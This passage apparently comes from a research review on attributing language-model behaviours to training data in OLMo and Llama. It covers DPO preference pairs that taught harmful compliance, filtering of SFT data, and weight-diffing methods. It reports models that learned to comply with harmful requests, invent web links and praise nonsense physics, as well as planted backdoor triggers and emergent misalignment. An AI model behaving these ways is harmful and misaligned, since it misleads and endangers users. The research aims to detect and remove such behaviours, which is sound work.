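Here $w_v$ is the value's vector, $h$ gives the activations and $N$ is the number of pairs. A positive result doesn't mean the value will rise, because the vectors may share a component that almost any dataset would align with. The method only predicts which values will rise relative to others. The predicted order had a rank correlation of 0.741 with the order of the actual changes, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

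Most of the change came from OLMo refusing less often after DPO, so the result is less impressive than it first looks for a method that needs no training run. For many values, the sample responses most in favour of the value are refusals. For instance, a model shows respect for intellectual property by declining to reproduce a protected text. When the model refuses less, all such values fall together. Anyone who knew that OLMo would refuse less, and how often each value's favourable responses were refusals, could have predicted much of the list's order.

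The 265 values are therefore far from 265 independent tests. If a single factor drove all of them, a method that predicted its direction correctly would get a high correlation, and one that predicted it wrongly would get a strongly negative one. The correlation of 0.741 is then closer to one correct prediction about refusal than to hundreds of predictions about values. Sun and colleagues similarly conclude that their method is probably just detecting this simpler change.

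Predicting the direction correctly is still somewhat informative, because you can't tell from the refusal content of each value whether refusals will become more or less common. The researchers also rebuilt the evaluation with queries and sample responses that involved no refusals. Predictions were still generally better than chance across the models they tested, but the values still moved together between safe and unsafe.

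Swapping the labels in the preference data exposed a further weakness in the formula. The researchers trained one copy of the SFT checkpoint on a sample of about 16,000 pairs and another on the same pairs with the chosen and rejected responses exchanged. The formula predicts exactly opposite changes for the two copies, but the exchanged labels clearly raised the values associated with refusal, while the original labels produced smaller and less predictable changes. This model seems to have been easier to push towards caution than away from it.

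The method also failed on a public harmlessness dataset. The chosen responses were safer than the rejected ones, so the formula predicted that training would make OLMo safer, but it made OLMo less safe. Even the chosen responses were much less safe than OLMo's own would have been, and the formula does not account for that.

### What a stage comparison leaves open

The DPO stage differs from the SFT stage in its data, its training objective and the model it starts from. If a behaviour changes between the SFT and DPO checkpoints, comparing them shows that the change happened during DPO, but not which examples caused it, or even whether particular examples did. The objective might matter more than the examples, or the stage might have had a different effect if it had come earlier.

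To test whether DPO affects later reinforcement learning, Ettinger and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to a 7-billion-parameter Think model, once directly after SFT and once after SFT and DPO. On BigBenchHard, a set of reasoning tasks, reinforcement learning lowered the score from 84.1 to 83.2 without DPO and raised it from 83.7 to 86.8 with DPO. Scores on this benchmark typically vary by only about 0.4 points between evaluations of the same model. The two runs used slightly different prompts, because the developers had removed those that each starting model found too easy. Even so, reinforcement learning seems to have helped on this benchmark only after DPO. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, it raised the score in both cases, from 57.9 to 63.1 without DPO and from 60.6 to 62.9 with DPO.

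Identifying the examples responsible for a behaviour requires changing the data within a stage, as researchers have done for OLMo's tendency to comply with harmful requests. Laubrock did this for judgements of authorship by fine-tuning the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 conversations from its original SFT mixture, with and without 2,000 additional news texts correctly labelled as written by a person or an AI. The additional texts improved the model's answers on newspaper articles and textbook summaries but reversed them on chat messages, so that the model rated human messages as more AI-like than AI ones. A probe trained on news texts in the base model made the same mistake, which suggests that the examples had taught the model to rely on features that indicate AI writing in news but human writing in chat.

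## Tracing an unwanted behaviour in OLMo to its preference data

During DPO, OLMo 2 7B began to comply with some harmful requests that its SFT checkpoint had refused. Nobody had planted this behaviour. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), a paper from the interpretability company Goodfire, Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri noticed it in responses to prompts from a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and traced much of it to particular preference pairs.

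The prompts combined a harmful request with an instruction about the form of the answer. Without that instruction, both the SFT and DPO checkpoints refused. Xiao and Aranguri collected 120 such prompts, sampled 100 answers per prompt from each checkpoint, and had GPT-5-mini judge which answers were harmful. The share of harmful answers rose sharply from SFT to DPO, and even more in the 32-billion-parameter model. The share also rose on a separate set of more naturally worded prompts.

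### What DPO learns from a preference pair

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which first trains a separate model to score answers. For a prompt $x$ with a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, DPO minimises

$$L = -\log \sigma(\beta \Delta), \qquad \Delta = \log\frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}$$

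Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model being trained gives to a response, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that a fixed reference model, the SFT checkpoint, gives to it. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference.

Suppose $\beta$ is 1. At the start of training the two models are identical, so $\Delta$ is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, $\Delta$ becomes $\log 4$ and the loss falls to 0.22. The pair's weight in the next update, $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, falls from 0.5 to 0.2, so DPO concentrates on pairs that the model still gets wrong. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes the variant used for OLMo 2, which sets $\beta$ to 5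 and divides each log ratio by the length of the response, so that long responses don't count for more just because they have more tokens.

If the chosen response complies with a harmful request and the rejected one refuses, DPO makes compliance more likely relative to refusal, even if the grader picked the compliant response only for its style.

The way the developers built OLMo 2's preference data makes such pairs likely. For each prompt, several models from a pool of 20 wrote answers, and GPT-4o graded them. The highest-graded answer became the chosen response, and one of the others, picked at random, became the rejected response. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) lists Yi, Gemma 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 models among the sources, along with OLMo's own SFT checkpoints. These models presumably differ in how readily they refuse, so one prompt could easily receive both a refusal and a compliant answer.

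### Ranking 378,000 pairs with a probe

Xiao and Aranguri represent the change in behaviour and each preference pair as vectors in the same space, then look for pairs that point in the same direction as the change.

To build the behaviour vector, they had another model, Grok 4, write 8,000 harmful requests, and added instructions about the form of the answer. They kept the 150 prompts on which only the DPO checkpoint gave harmful answers, and only when the added instruction was present. For each of these, they ran the SFT checkpoint over both checkpoints' answers and averaged its activations over each answer. The behaviour vector is the average difference:

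$$b = \frac{1}{150}\sum_{k=1}^{150}\left(h(\text{DPO answer}_k) - h(\text{SFT answer}_k)\right)$$

Each preference pair $i$ gets a vector of its own from the same layer of the SFT checkpoint, and a score equal to the cosine similarity between the two vectors:

$$d_i = h(\text{chosen}_i) - h(\text{rejected}_i), \qquad s_i = \frac{b \cdot d_i}{\|b\|\,\|d_i\|}$$

The score is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The pair vectors are the same kind of difference that Sun and colleagues averaged over a whole dataset to predict changes in OLMo's values. Here each pair has its own score, so the researchers can pick out individual examples.

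In the five highest-ranked pairs, with scores of 0.57 to 0.59, the chosen response complies with a harmful or sexually explicit request and the rejected one refuses. Many of the high-ranked prompts also give detailed instructions about tone and format. In the five lowest-ranked pairs, with scores down to −0.63, the chosen response refuses and the rejected one complies. Training on this data therefore encouraged both compliance and refusal, and someone who read only a few examples could have predicted a change in either direction.

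As a check, the researchers added the behaviour vector to the SFT checkpoint's activations. The model then complied with many of the requests that included an instruction about form, while its answers to the bare requests hardly changed. The vector therefore captures more than a general willingness to comply. But the researchers chose the vector's layer using the same 120 prompts they later used to score the retrained models, which may have given their method a slight advantage over others.

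### Retraining on altered data

A high score shows only that a pair resembles the behaviour. Xiao and Aranguri tested whether the high-ranked pairs caused the behaviour by altering the data and repeating DPO from the SFT checkpoint. The table compares the results with those of a model retrained on the unaltered data.

| Change to the preference data | Reduction in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
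| Swap the chosen and rejected labels on those pairs | 78% |
| Remove every pair with a response from any of four models | 84% |

Removing preference data is the cleanest test of whether it caused the unwanted behaviour. Removing about 8% of the data left scores for maths and instruction following about the same, but the model refused slightly more harmless requests.

Swapping the labels had a larger effect, which Xiao and Aranguri take as a sign that many pairs were mislabelled. Reading the top pairs supports that, but the extra reduction doesn't, because swapping adds thousands of examples that teach refusal. These would probably make the model more cautious even if the original pairs had done nothing. Swapping also slightly lowered the maths score.

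For the third test, the researchers calculated how often each of the 20 models' chosen responses appeared among the 3,000 highest-ranked pairs, and dropped the four models with the highest rates. This removes much more data. If all 20 models had contributed equally, about 37% of the pairs would contain a response from at least one of the four. The researchers tried four rankings, two from versions of the probe and two from versions of a language-model judge, and each gave a different set of four models. The most effective set to remove came from a version of the probe that compares each pair with each of the 150 behaviour differences and keeps the highest similarity. The result shows that data from these four models contributed to the behaviour, but not that they were the only ones responsible.

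### A gradient method and a language-model judge

Xiao and Aranguri compared the probe with two other ways of ranking the pairs. First, they adapted LESS, the gradient method that Jiao and colleagues had tested on facts, to the DPO loss. It favours pairs whose gradients align with those of 150 examples of the unwanted behaviour. Second, they used a language-model judge, GPT-5-mini, to rate both responses in each pair for toxicity from 0 to 100, and ranked the pairs by the difference between the two ratings.

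Removing the probe's top 30,000 pairs reduced the behaviour more than removing the top 30,000 from any other method. With the smallest removals, the judge and the gradient method did better than the probe. A tester who can inspect only a few thousand pairs might therefore prefer one of those two, although small gaps between methods could come from variation between training runs.

Ranking the whole dataset cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with the gradient method and $500 with the judge. The $30 doesn't include building the probe. To find the 150 prompts, the researchers sampled 100 answers to each of 8,000 requests, with and without the added instruction, from each of two checkpoints. GPT-5-mini scored all 3.2 million answers, whereas the judge scored only about 756,000 responses for $500. The probe was still cheaper than the gradient method, which used the same 150 prompts. The judge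 didn't need this preparation, so it may have been the cheapest overall.

*Concept Influence* (2026) helps explain why a probe can compete with gradients. It reports that simple probe-based methods are a first-order approximation to a form of influence function and give comparable results more than ten times faster.

### Predicting changes before training

Xiao and Aranguri started with a known behaviour and looked for its cause. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, a later study from Goodfire, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) instead tried to predict from the data what DPO would change. They mostly trained Llama 3.1 8B, rather than an OLMo model, on OLMo 3's Dolci Instruct datasets.

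The researchers put Llama through SFT, then trained a sparse autoencoder on its activations. They ran both responses in each preference pair through the model and the autoencoder and recorded which features were active. To get broader concepts, they grouped features that tend to be active together. For each pair, a concept's score is the share of its features active only in the chosen response minus the share active only in the rejected one. If a concept has ten features, with four active only in the chosen response and one only in the rejected response, its score is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3.

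They also grouped the pairs by the topics of their responses, ignoring which response was chosen. They then compared a concept's average score $\bar{u}$ in each group with its average elsewhere:

$$\text{effect} = \bar{u}_{\text{in the group}} - \bar{u}_{\text{in all other pairs}}$$

The subtraction matters because chosen responses may be longer, which would activate more features of every kind. A strongly positive effect predicts that DPO will strengthen the concept on that topic. A second version of the method groups the data by prompt type to find changes that occur only in a particular context.

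To test the predictions, the researchers ran DPO and compared the features in the SFT and DPO models' answers to Dolci prompts. The topic-based version's predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in the actual changes ($R^2 = 0.9$). The prompt-based version had an $R^2$ of 0.58. The researchers expected the lower score because many of its prompt groups make up only about 0.1% of the data.

*Predictive Data Debugging*, Goodfire's post about the study, reports only the 0.9. But the study's more surprising findings, such as invented links and praise for nonsense physics, came from the prompt-based version. The test also used prompts from the training data and measured the outcome with the same autoencoder that produced the predictions. It shows that the predicted features changed, but not that the researchers described those features correctly. A few broad changes, such as heavier formatting,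 could account for much of the 0.9.

### Weaker refusals in four models

The topic-based version predicted that DPO would weaken refusals, and DPO did weaken them in all four models tested. Bhalla and colleagues scored each preference pair along a refusal direction, found by comparing the SFT model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts. They then dropped the 5% of pairs in which the rejected response looked most like a refusal compared with the chosen one.

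Another fix, reward shaping, keeps every pair but adds the refusal scores to the DPO objective:

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\Delta + \lambda(r_c - r_r)\right)$$

Here $r_c$ and $r_r$ are the refusal scores of the chosen and rejected responses, and $\lambda$ is negative. Suppose $\lambda$ is −2 and training has just begun, so $\Delta$ is 0. If the chosen response complies and its refusal score is one point lower than the rejected response's, the pair's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.12. If the chosen response refuses and its score is one point higher, the weight rises to 0.88. Training therefore gives more weight to pairs that teach refusal than to pairs that teach compliance.

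The table shows the average rate of harmful responses on safety benchmarks. The fixes shown use the best settings tried for each model. The 70-billion-parameter model used the older Tülu 3 data.

| Model | SFT | DPO | DPO, 5% of pairs removed | DPO with reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% | 21.7% | 15.6% | 4.0% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 12.0% | 13.2% | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 9.0% | 14.3% | 5.1% | 3.4% |
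| Tülu 3 70B | 7.4% | 19.7% | 5.0% | 0.3% |

Removing the pairs brought the rate back to the SFT level or below, so they evidently contributed to the problem. Removing them also kept most of DPO's gains on general benchmarks. Reward shaping lowered the rate further, but, like swapping labels, it trains the model to refuse, so its result doesn't measure the share of harmful responses that the data caused. Reward shaping also lowered compliance with harmless requests in all four models compared with plain DPO, from 98% to 80% in OLMo 3 7B.

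### Invented links and praise for nonsense physics

The researchers used the prompt-based version to find four narrower behaviours, which they tested on Llama 3.1 8B with 100 prompts each. When users asked for resources on sensitive topics, the DPO model gave many more web links, almost all of them invented. When users sent physics questions full of meaningless equations, it praised them more. It also became better at identifying benchmarks from descriptions, and complied more often with requests for a genre of fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and the fish die.

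| Behaviour | SFT | DPO | DPO with the best fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links that did not work | 37 | 412 | 354 |
| Praise for the user, on a scale of 1 to 7 | 1.32 | 2.18 | 1.80 |
| Benchmarks correctly identified | 8% | 25% | 23% |
| Fan-fiction content score | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83 |

None of the fixes brought a behaviour even halfway back to its SFT level, and only the reduction in links was statistically reliable.

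The result for links suggests that the training examples resembling a behaviour may not be its main cause. The researchers used an automatic search for web addresses in the chosen responses to remove 9,732 pairs, but the DPO model still produced almost ten times as many broken links as the SFT model. DPO can apparently teach a model to invent links without many examples of them. Other pairs may reward answers that look authoritative, although the study didn't test this.

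Removing the preference pairs that matched the fan fiction also made almost no difference. Bhalla and colleagues then found a substantially larger group of similar examples in the SFT data. They suggest that SFT taught the behaviour and that other preference pairs, perhaps ones about fan fiction in general, amplified it. If so, an attribution method that ranks only preference pairs would miss part of the cause.

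The physics result shows that an answer key can be too coarse. On general sycophancy benchmarks, the model scored about the same before and after DPO. A grader relying on those benchmarks would reject the finding "flatters users more after DPO", even though it was true for nonsense physics.

Accounts of such findings also need checking against the experiments. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2, 2026) writes in a post about the study that preference training made OLMo more willing to produce the fish stories, but Bhalla and colleagues tested that behaviour on Llama.

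### A planted behaviour as a check

Bhalla and colleagues also planted behaviours in the data to validate their fixes, even though it already contained many unplanned ones. To make the model mention goblins, they rewrote about 5% of the SFT responses and replaced a similar share of the preference pairs. The model then mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to benchmark questions. They planted other traits in the same way, such as excessive formality and overconfidence. Four kinds of fix, including reward shaping, reduced the planted traits, although removing individual words worked less well for the more diffuse ones.

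The researchers built the vectors for detecting each trait from examples written to show that trait, so this experiment tested only whether they could remove a behaviour they already knew about. Goodfire nevertheless presents the goblins as evidence that its method can both find and fix a problem.

The company is also building these techniques into Silico, a product it sells to model developers, so it has a commercial interest in how well they appear to work. Outsiders can repeat the main tests using the public data and checkpoints.

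### Why the tracing worked and what is still unproved

The OLMo 2 case had several advantages. The behaviour was narrow, and an automated judge could measure it on a fixed set of prompts. Checkpoints from before and after DPO showed when it appeared, and the preference data included thousands of pairs that directly demonstrated it. DPO also takes little enough compute to repeat many times. In contrast, *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, a post about OLMo's SFT data, reports that for most behaviours, removing the examples picked by attribution methods worked no better than removing random ones.

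The researchers also knew what to look for, because they had found the behaviour in real prompts before building the probe. They later tried to discover behaviours without that knowledge, by comparing random chat prompts with random preference pairs and grouping those with similar vectors. Some groups showed increased compliance with harmful requests, and others showed changes in formatting or longer greetings. Xiao and Aranguri don't claim that this method would have led them to the behaviour they had started with.

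It is also unclear why the instruction about form matters. Many of the top-ranked pairs contain detailed instructions, so the model may have learned to prioritise following them over refusing. But removing the language-model judge's top pairs worked no better when it scored responses for both instruction-following and toxicity than when it scored toxicity alone. A separate test could compare removing only the harmful pairs with such instructions to removing only those without them.

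Removing the top 30,000 pairs left 37% of the behaviour in place. Some of the remainder may come from lower-ranked pairs that also teach compliance, from harmless pairs that reward following instructions closely, or from earlier training. The researchers removed the 30,000 pairs as a group, so many of them may have had no effect. A tester therefore shouldn't treat them as the correct answers when scoring another attribution method. A fairer test is to remove the other method's own top 30,000 pairs, repeat DPO from the same checkpoint, and see whether harmful answers fall by more than 63%.

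## When the data are known but the cause of a behaviour is not

Researchers at Goodfire prevented most of OLMo 2's new compliance with harmful requests by removing suspect preference pairs. Rosser and Lee tried the same approach on OLMo 3's SFT data in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026), and it clearly worked for only one of seven behaviours. They could read every training example and had several methods for ranking them, but retraining mostly failed to confirm that the top-ranked examples mattered.

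### Filtering OLMo 3's SFT data

Rosser and Lee started from the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 checkpoint that had finished mid-training. To save compute, they trained on a 1% sample of the Think SFT data, about 25,000 examples, and used a low-rank adapter instead of changing all the weights. An adapter leaves each original weight matrix $W$ as it is and adds the product of two much smaller matrices:

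$$W' = W + BA$$

Here $B$ has 64 columns and $A$ has 64 rows. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, training sets about 0.5 million numbers instead of 16.8 million.

The researchers handpicked seven behaviours that set the SFT model apart from the mid-trained checkpoint:

- using bold text and other formatting
- presenting both sides of an issue
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning liberal on political questions
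- favouring the Chinese government's positions
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

For each behaviour, they wrote 100 test questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the answers. They then ranked the training examples with a language-model judge, a probe, a comparison of activations, and EK-FAC, the approximate influence function. They removed the top 10% or 25% of examples, retrained the adapter, and compared the result with that of removing the same number of examples at random.

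Refusal was the only behaviour that fell clearly more when the probe's top examples were removed than when random examples were removed. Removing the top examples for ethical frameworks also seemed to work, but the retrained model scored like the mid-trained checkpoint on every other behaviour too, so that training run had apparently failed to produce an assistant.

It is especially surprising that removing 2,500 examples chosen for this behaviour didn't make the model validate users' feelings any less, because only about 0.2% of the examples, or roughly 50, combine "valid" with a word like "feelings" or "concern". This may be partly because the judge was instructed to ignore each example's topic and look for indirect influences such as deference to the user, though the other methods did no better.

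The researchers didn't need a ranking to study bold text. They removed the bold markup from all the training data and retrained the model, but the share of answers with bold text did not fall.

They also trained adapters on only the coding examples, or only the reasoning and science examples. Every behaviour except refusal appeared, although bold text and validation of feelings were weaker. Refusal came back when they added the examples ranked highest for it to the coding data. Removing these examples weakens refusal, so both results suggest that the examples contribute to it.

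### The same methods on planted data

To check that their methods worked at all, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary chats. Training on this mixture causes emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad advice also gives harmful answers on other subjects. They then used each method to choose 6,000 examples to remove.

| Method | Bad examples found | Misaligned answers after retraining |
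|---|---|---|
| No removal | none | 18.72% |
| Random removal | 50.3% | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.15% |
| Activation comparison | 67.6% | 6.14% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.65% |
| Language-model judge | 97.3% | 0.00% |
| Perfect removal | 100% | 0.00% |

The judge missed 163 bad examples, but these weren't enough to cause measurable misalignment. EK-FAC found slightly more of the bad examples than the activation comparison did, yet left about twice as much misalignment. The share of planted examples a method finds is therefore an imperfect guide to how much misalignment will remain after retraining, although the difference between these two methods could be partly chance because it comes from one run of each.

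The same methods pass on planted data and fail on most of the natural behaviours. The planted test was easier because half of the data was bad, all of it concerned one subject, and the number of examples removed matched the number planted. A judge could do well just by recognising investment advice. The test shows that the methods can find a distinct source when there is one, but OLMo's tendency to present both sides may not have one in the SFT data.

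### Taught or elicited

One possible explanation is that SFT does teach these behaviours, but through small contributions from nearly every example. Removing any 10% of the data would then have about the same small effect. Rosser and Lee tested this for one behaviour, presenting both sides, by removing more and more examples. Using the judge's ranking to choose which examples to remove was never more effective than choosing at random, and the behaviour declined at about the same rate either way, as this explanation predicts.

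The coding runs are harder to explain this way, because solutions to programming problems would have to teach a political lean. This is possible if the models that wrote the training answers left traces of their character in all of them. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (2026) reports a result that points in this direction. The researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's SFT data, with answers written by Gemini 3.1 Pro. The trained model often expressed doubt that the year was 2026. Dropping the 734 prompts whose answers mentioned a date made almost no difference, but keeping those prompts and replacing their answers with the ones from OLMo's dataset removed the confusion. When the 734 prompts were dropped, something in the remaining Gemini answers apparently still caused the confusion.

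Replacing answers is a stronger intervention than deleting them, because the new answers teach the model to do something else. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the two on four models in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*. They used influence functions to select 2.5% of the SFT examples, then deleted them, doubled their weight or rewrote their answers. Only rewriting had strong and consistent effects. In OLMo 2 7B, deleting the examples that most supported refusal lowered the score on HarmBench, a safety benchmark, from 0.841 to 0.825. Rewriting the answers in those examples to comply lowered it to 0.416. Rewriting random examples also lowered it, to 0.631, so much of the effect came from the new answers rather than the choice of examples.

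Rosser and Lee suspect instead that the model had already learned most of the behaviours before SFT, as parts of one or more assistant characters, and that SFT mainly made it adopt such a character consistently. If so, almost any chat data could bring out all of these behaviours together.

OLMo 3's mid-training data make this plausible. Ettinger and colleagues report that the data include 1.45 million documents from Tülu 3's SFT mixture, about 58 times as many as in Rosser and Lee's whole SFT sample, and several billion tokens of reasoning traces. Removing 2,500 SFT examples does not remove any of this mid-training data.

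Two tests on the mid-trained checkpoint support the idea. In one, the researchers started each of its responses with "Okay,", a common opening in its reasoning traces. This moved all the behaviours except refusal towards their SFT levels, and some reached them. In the other, they cut off answers from the published SFT model just before a behaviour appeared and had both models continue. The mid-trained checkpoint also went on to show most of the behaviours, but not validating feelings or refusing, so SFT seems to have taught those two.

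But filtering may not remove a behaviour even if SFT taught it. Filtering worked for refusal and failed for validating feelings, though SFT seems to have taught both. The idea of an elicited character explains the failures for political lean and presenting both sides much better than it explains the failure for validating feelings.

*Behavioral Couplings* (2026) shows that this kind of elicitation can happen. A "formation" stage of training linked pairs of behaviours but left both at or near zero. Further training on one of them, such as naming the owl as a favourite animal, then brought out the other as well. Without the formation stage, only the trained behaviour appeared. A model can therefore score zero on a behaviour and still start showing it after training that looks unrelated. The researchers planted these links, so the experiment can't show how common they are in ordinary models.

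Some behaviours seem to be naturally bundled together in preference data. Bhalla and colleagues tried to stop DPO from increasing five formatting habits in Llama 3.1 8B: bold text, emojis, tables, horizontal lines and em dashes. Their best methods, which removed individual tokens or adjusted the reward, brought the habits back to roughly their SFT rates. But targeting one habit usually reduced the others too, which suggests the model had partly learned a general style.

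Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* attributes most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties to the combination of pretraining and SFT, not to reinforcement learning. It doesn't separate the contributions of the two stages, so SFT could have taught the model these properties or elicited what it had already learned in pretraining.

### The small adapter and missed examples

The experiment might also be misleading. The adapter model separated its reasoning cleanly from its answer in 97.6% of responses, up from 35.2% for the mid-trained checkpoint. But only 49% of its responses were usable assistant answers, compared with 14.5% for the mid-trained checkpoint and 98% for the published SFT model. A change in a behaviour score can therefore mean that the model became a better or worse assistant in general. Small effects would also be hard to detect with 100 questions, because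 chance alone typically moves the measured rate by about 5 points when a behaviour appears in half of the answers.

The adapter can't be the whole explanation, because Luo and colleagues and Google DeepMind also found that deletion had little effect in other models. But full SFT on nearly a hundred times as much data might teach behaviours that the small sample could only elicit, in which case filtering might work better.

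Filters can also miss examples that matter, and *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) warns that a model may learn from just a few mislabelled ones. In the planted test, the 163 missed examples did no harm. But the whole SFT sample contains fewer than a third as many examples that mention valid feelings, so a few misses could matter more there.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

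Three retraining experiments would help, each repeated with several seeds. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Explanation | Leave chat and reasoning data out of mid-training, then run the same SFT | Keep mid-training, but replace all SFT answers with ones from models that lack the behaviour | Filter the full SFT data and train all the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT teaches the behaviour through many examples | Behaviour remains | Behaviour disappears | No better than random removal |
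| Mid-training teaches it and SFT elicits it | Behaviour weakens or disappears | Behaviour remains | No better than random removal |
| The small adapter or sample hid the effect of filtering | No prediction | No prediction | Better than random removal |

Changing the mid-training data is the most direct test of elicitation. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reports a similar intervention on models mid-trained on documents about a charter of good behaviour. Researchers replaced demonstrations of two clauses with equally long descriptions of models following those clauses, and mid-training then did less to make the models follow them. So mid-training data can affect behaviour that researchers measure only after later fine-tuning.

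Rosser and Lee ran a rough version of this test by starting from the OLMo 3 checkpoint saved before mid-training. They had to train four times as long to get a coherent assistant, but it showed mostly the same behaviours, so mid-training is not their only possible source. From this starting point, filtering worked somewhat better, especially for the behaviour of validating feelings, and narrow data such as coding problems reproduced less of the full assistant's behaviour. Both results fit the idea that mid-training makes behaviours easier to elicit, but the longer SFT could also have taught more of them directly.

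Replacing the SFT answers takes fewer resources, but it requires a model that doesn't have the behaviour. Such a model may be easy to find if the behaviour is doubting the date, but very hard if it is presenting both sides, which many chat models do. The cause may also differ between behaviours, or one behaviour may have a mixture of causes.

### Topic shares and detected changes in *Watch the Weights*

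If filtering can't identify the cause, a tester might fall back on counting topics, expecting a diffing method to find more changes related to topics that are common in the training data. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, checked this on an earlier 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. Their method breaks the difference between the fine-tuned and base weights into separate directions, ordered by size:

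$$W_{\text{post}} - W_{\text{base}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each term adds an output along the direction $u_i$, and $\sigma_i$ is the size of the term. The researchers kept the 20 directions with the largest $\sigma_i$ from each of two matrices in every layer. For each direction, they searched a million chats for those whose activations aligned with it most and least. GPT-5.1 then summarised samples of these chats in at most ten words.

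Nine set-ups had a planted backdoor, a trigger phrase that switches off a model's safety training. In eight of them, the method flagged at least 93% of the responses to prompts containing the trigger. To check the method's findings on OLMo, Zhong and Raghunathan had a language model classify 3,000 training examples by topic.

| Topic | Share of SFT data | Share of DPO data | Directions found |
|---|---|---|---|
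| Maths | 7.74% | 4.84% | 15 |
| Marketing | 5.77% | 3.71% | 2 |
| Translation | 5.57% | 7.30% | 37 |
| Politics | 3.74% | 1.74% | 0 |
| Refusal | 1.13% | 0.47% | 16 |
| Poetry | 0.97% | 1.27% | 3 |
| Prompts for Midjourney, an image generator | 0.13% | 0.10% | 3 |
| Emojis | 0.13% | 0.07% | 1 |
| Chinese ideology | 0.10% | 0.13% | 0 |

The rank correlation between a topic's share of the SFT data and its number of directions is about 0.45, which could easily be chance with nine topics. Refusal has slightly more directions than maths but about a seventh as much SFT data.

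Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that having data on a topic may not be enough to change behaviour. OLMo solved only 8.5% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school maths questions, despite all the maths in its training data. The method may also have missed changes, because it can detect only behaviours that occur in the million chats, and the ten-word summaries lose information. For one direction in Llama, two of the ten sampled chats were about Chinese politics, but the summary mentioned only where the texts broke off. The absence of political directions in OLMo could therefore mean that training changed nothing about politics, or that the summaries omitted the topic.

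The number of directions a model has for a behaviour doesn't reliably predict how often it shows that behaviour. OLMo had one emoji direction and Llama had two, yet OLMo used emojis in 26% of its answers to suitable prompts and Llama in 6%. Zhong and Raghunathan recommend testing behaviour directly as the main check on their method.

### What a tester can score

A tester can still score some claims about a model whose training effects are only partly known. If the developer has listed an effect and confirmed it with a comparison, as with the length filter in OLMo 3's preference data, the tester can check whether a method finds it. The tester should report the result as recall on the listed effects. Topics in a dataset don't belong on the list, because their presence doesn't show that they had an effect.

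For findings that aren't on the list, the tester can check whether they predict the models' answers to new prompts, as Kempf and colleagues did. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) adds the precaution of hiding from the judge which model wrote each answer. One language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and proposes a difference. A second model, the judge, then sees the proposed difference and a single answer to a held-out prompt, and rates from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits one model's described behaviour rather than the other's. If the proposed difference is wrong, these ratings shouldn't separate the two models. A judge that knew which model wrote an answer might rate it to match the proposed difference even if the answer didn't show it.

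Claims about which examples caused a behaviour need retraining, with random removal of the same number of examples as the comparison. Where the tester knows what perfect removal would achieve, a simple score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{B_{\text{random}} - B_{\text{method}}}{B_{\text{random}} - B_{\text{perfect}}}$$

Here $B$ is how often the behaviour appears after each kind of removal. In Rosser and Lee's planted test, the judge scores 100%, the probe 81%, the activation comparison 56% and EK-FAC 13%. For a natural behaviour, nobody knows $B_{\text{perfect}}$, so the tester can report only the difference from random removal and how much it varies between seeds. The tester should also check that the retrained model still works as an assistant. This check would have caught the misleading result for ethical frameworks.

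If removing those examples doesn't stop the behaviour, that is evidence that the behaviour doesn't depend on them. They might still be able to produce it, which the tester can check by adding them to data that don't produce the behaviour, as Rosser and Lee did for refusal.

None of these scores measures completeness, which would require a full list of what training changed. Rosser and Lee's seven behaviours can't serve as that list, because they are only the ones the researchers looked for and chose to study.

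## Distilled students with a known teacher

In Google DeepMind's experiment, Gemini's doubts about the year seemed to come from the model that had written the training answers, not from any particular answers a filter could identify. This kind of influence is easier to study in distillation, which trains one model (the student) to imitate another (the teacher), often to get most of a large model's ability into a smaller one. The student usually learns from text the teacher wrote, but in logit distillation it learns to match the teacher's probabilities for the next token.

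A distillation record lists the teacher and the starting model, and sometimes includes the training text. A tester can therefore measure a trait, such as a refusal, an error or a habit of style, in the teacher, the starting model and the student. This comparison gives only partial ground truth, because a student can share a trait with its teacher without having learned it from the teacher.

### Subliminal learning

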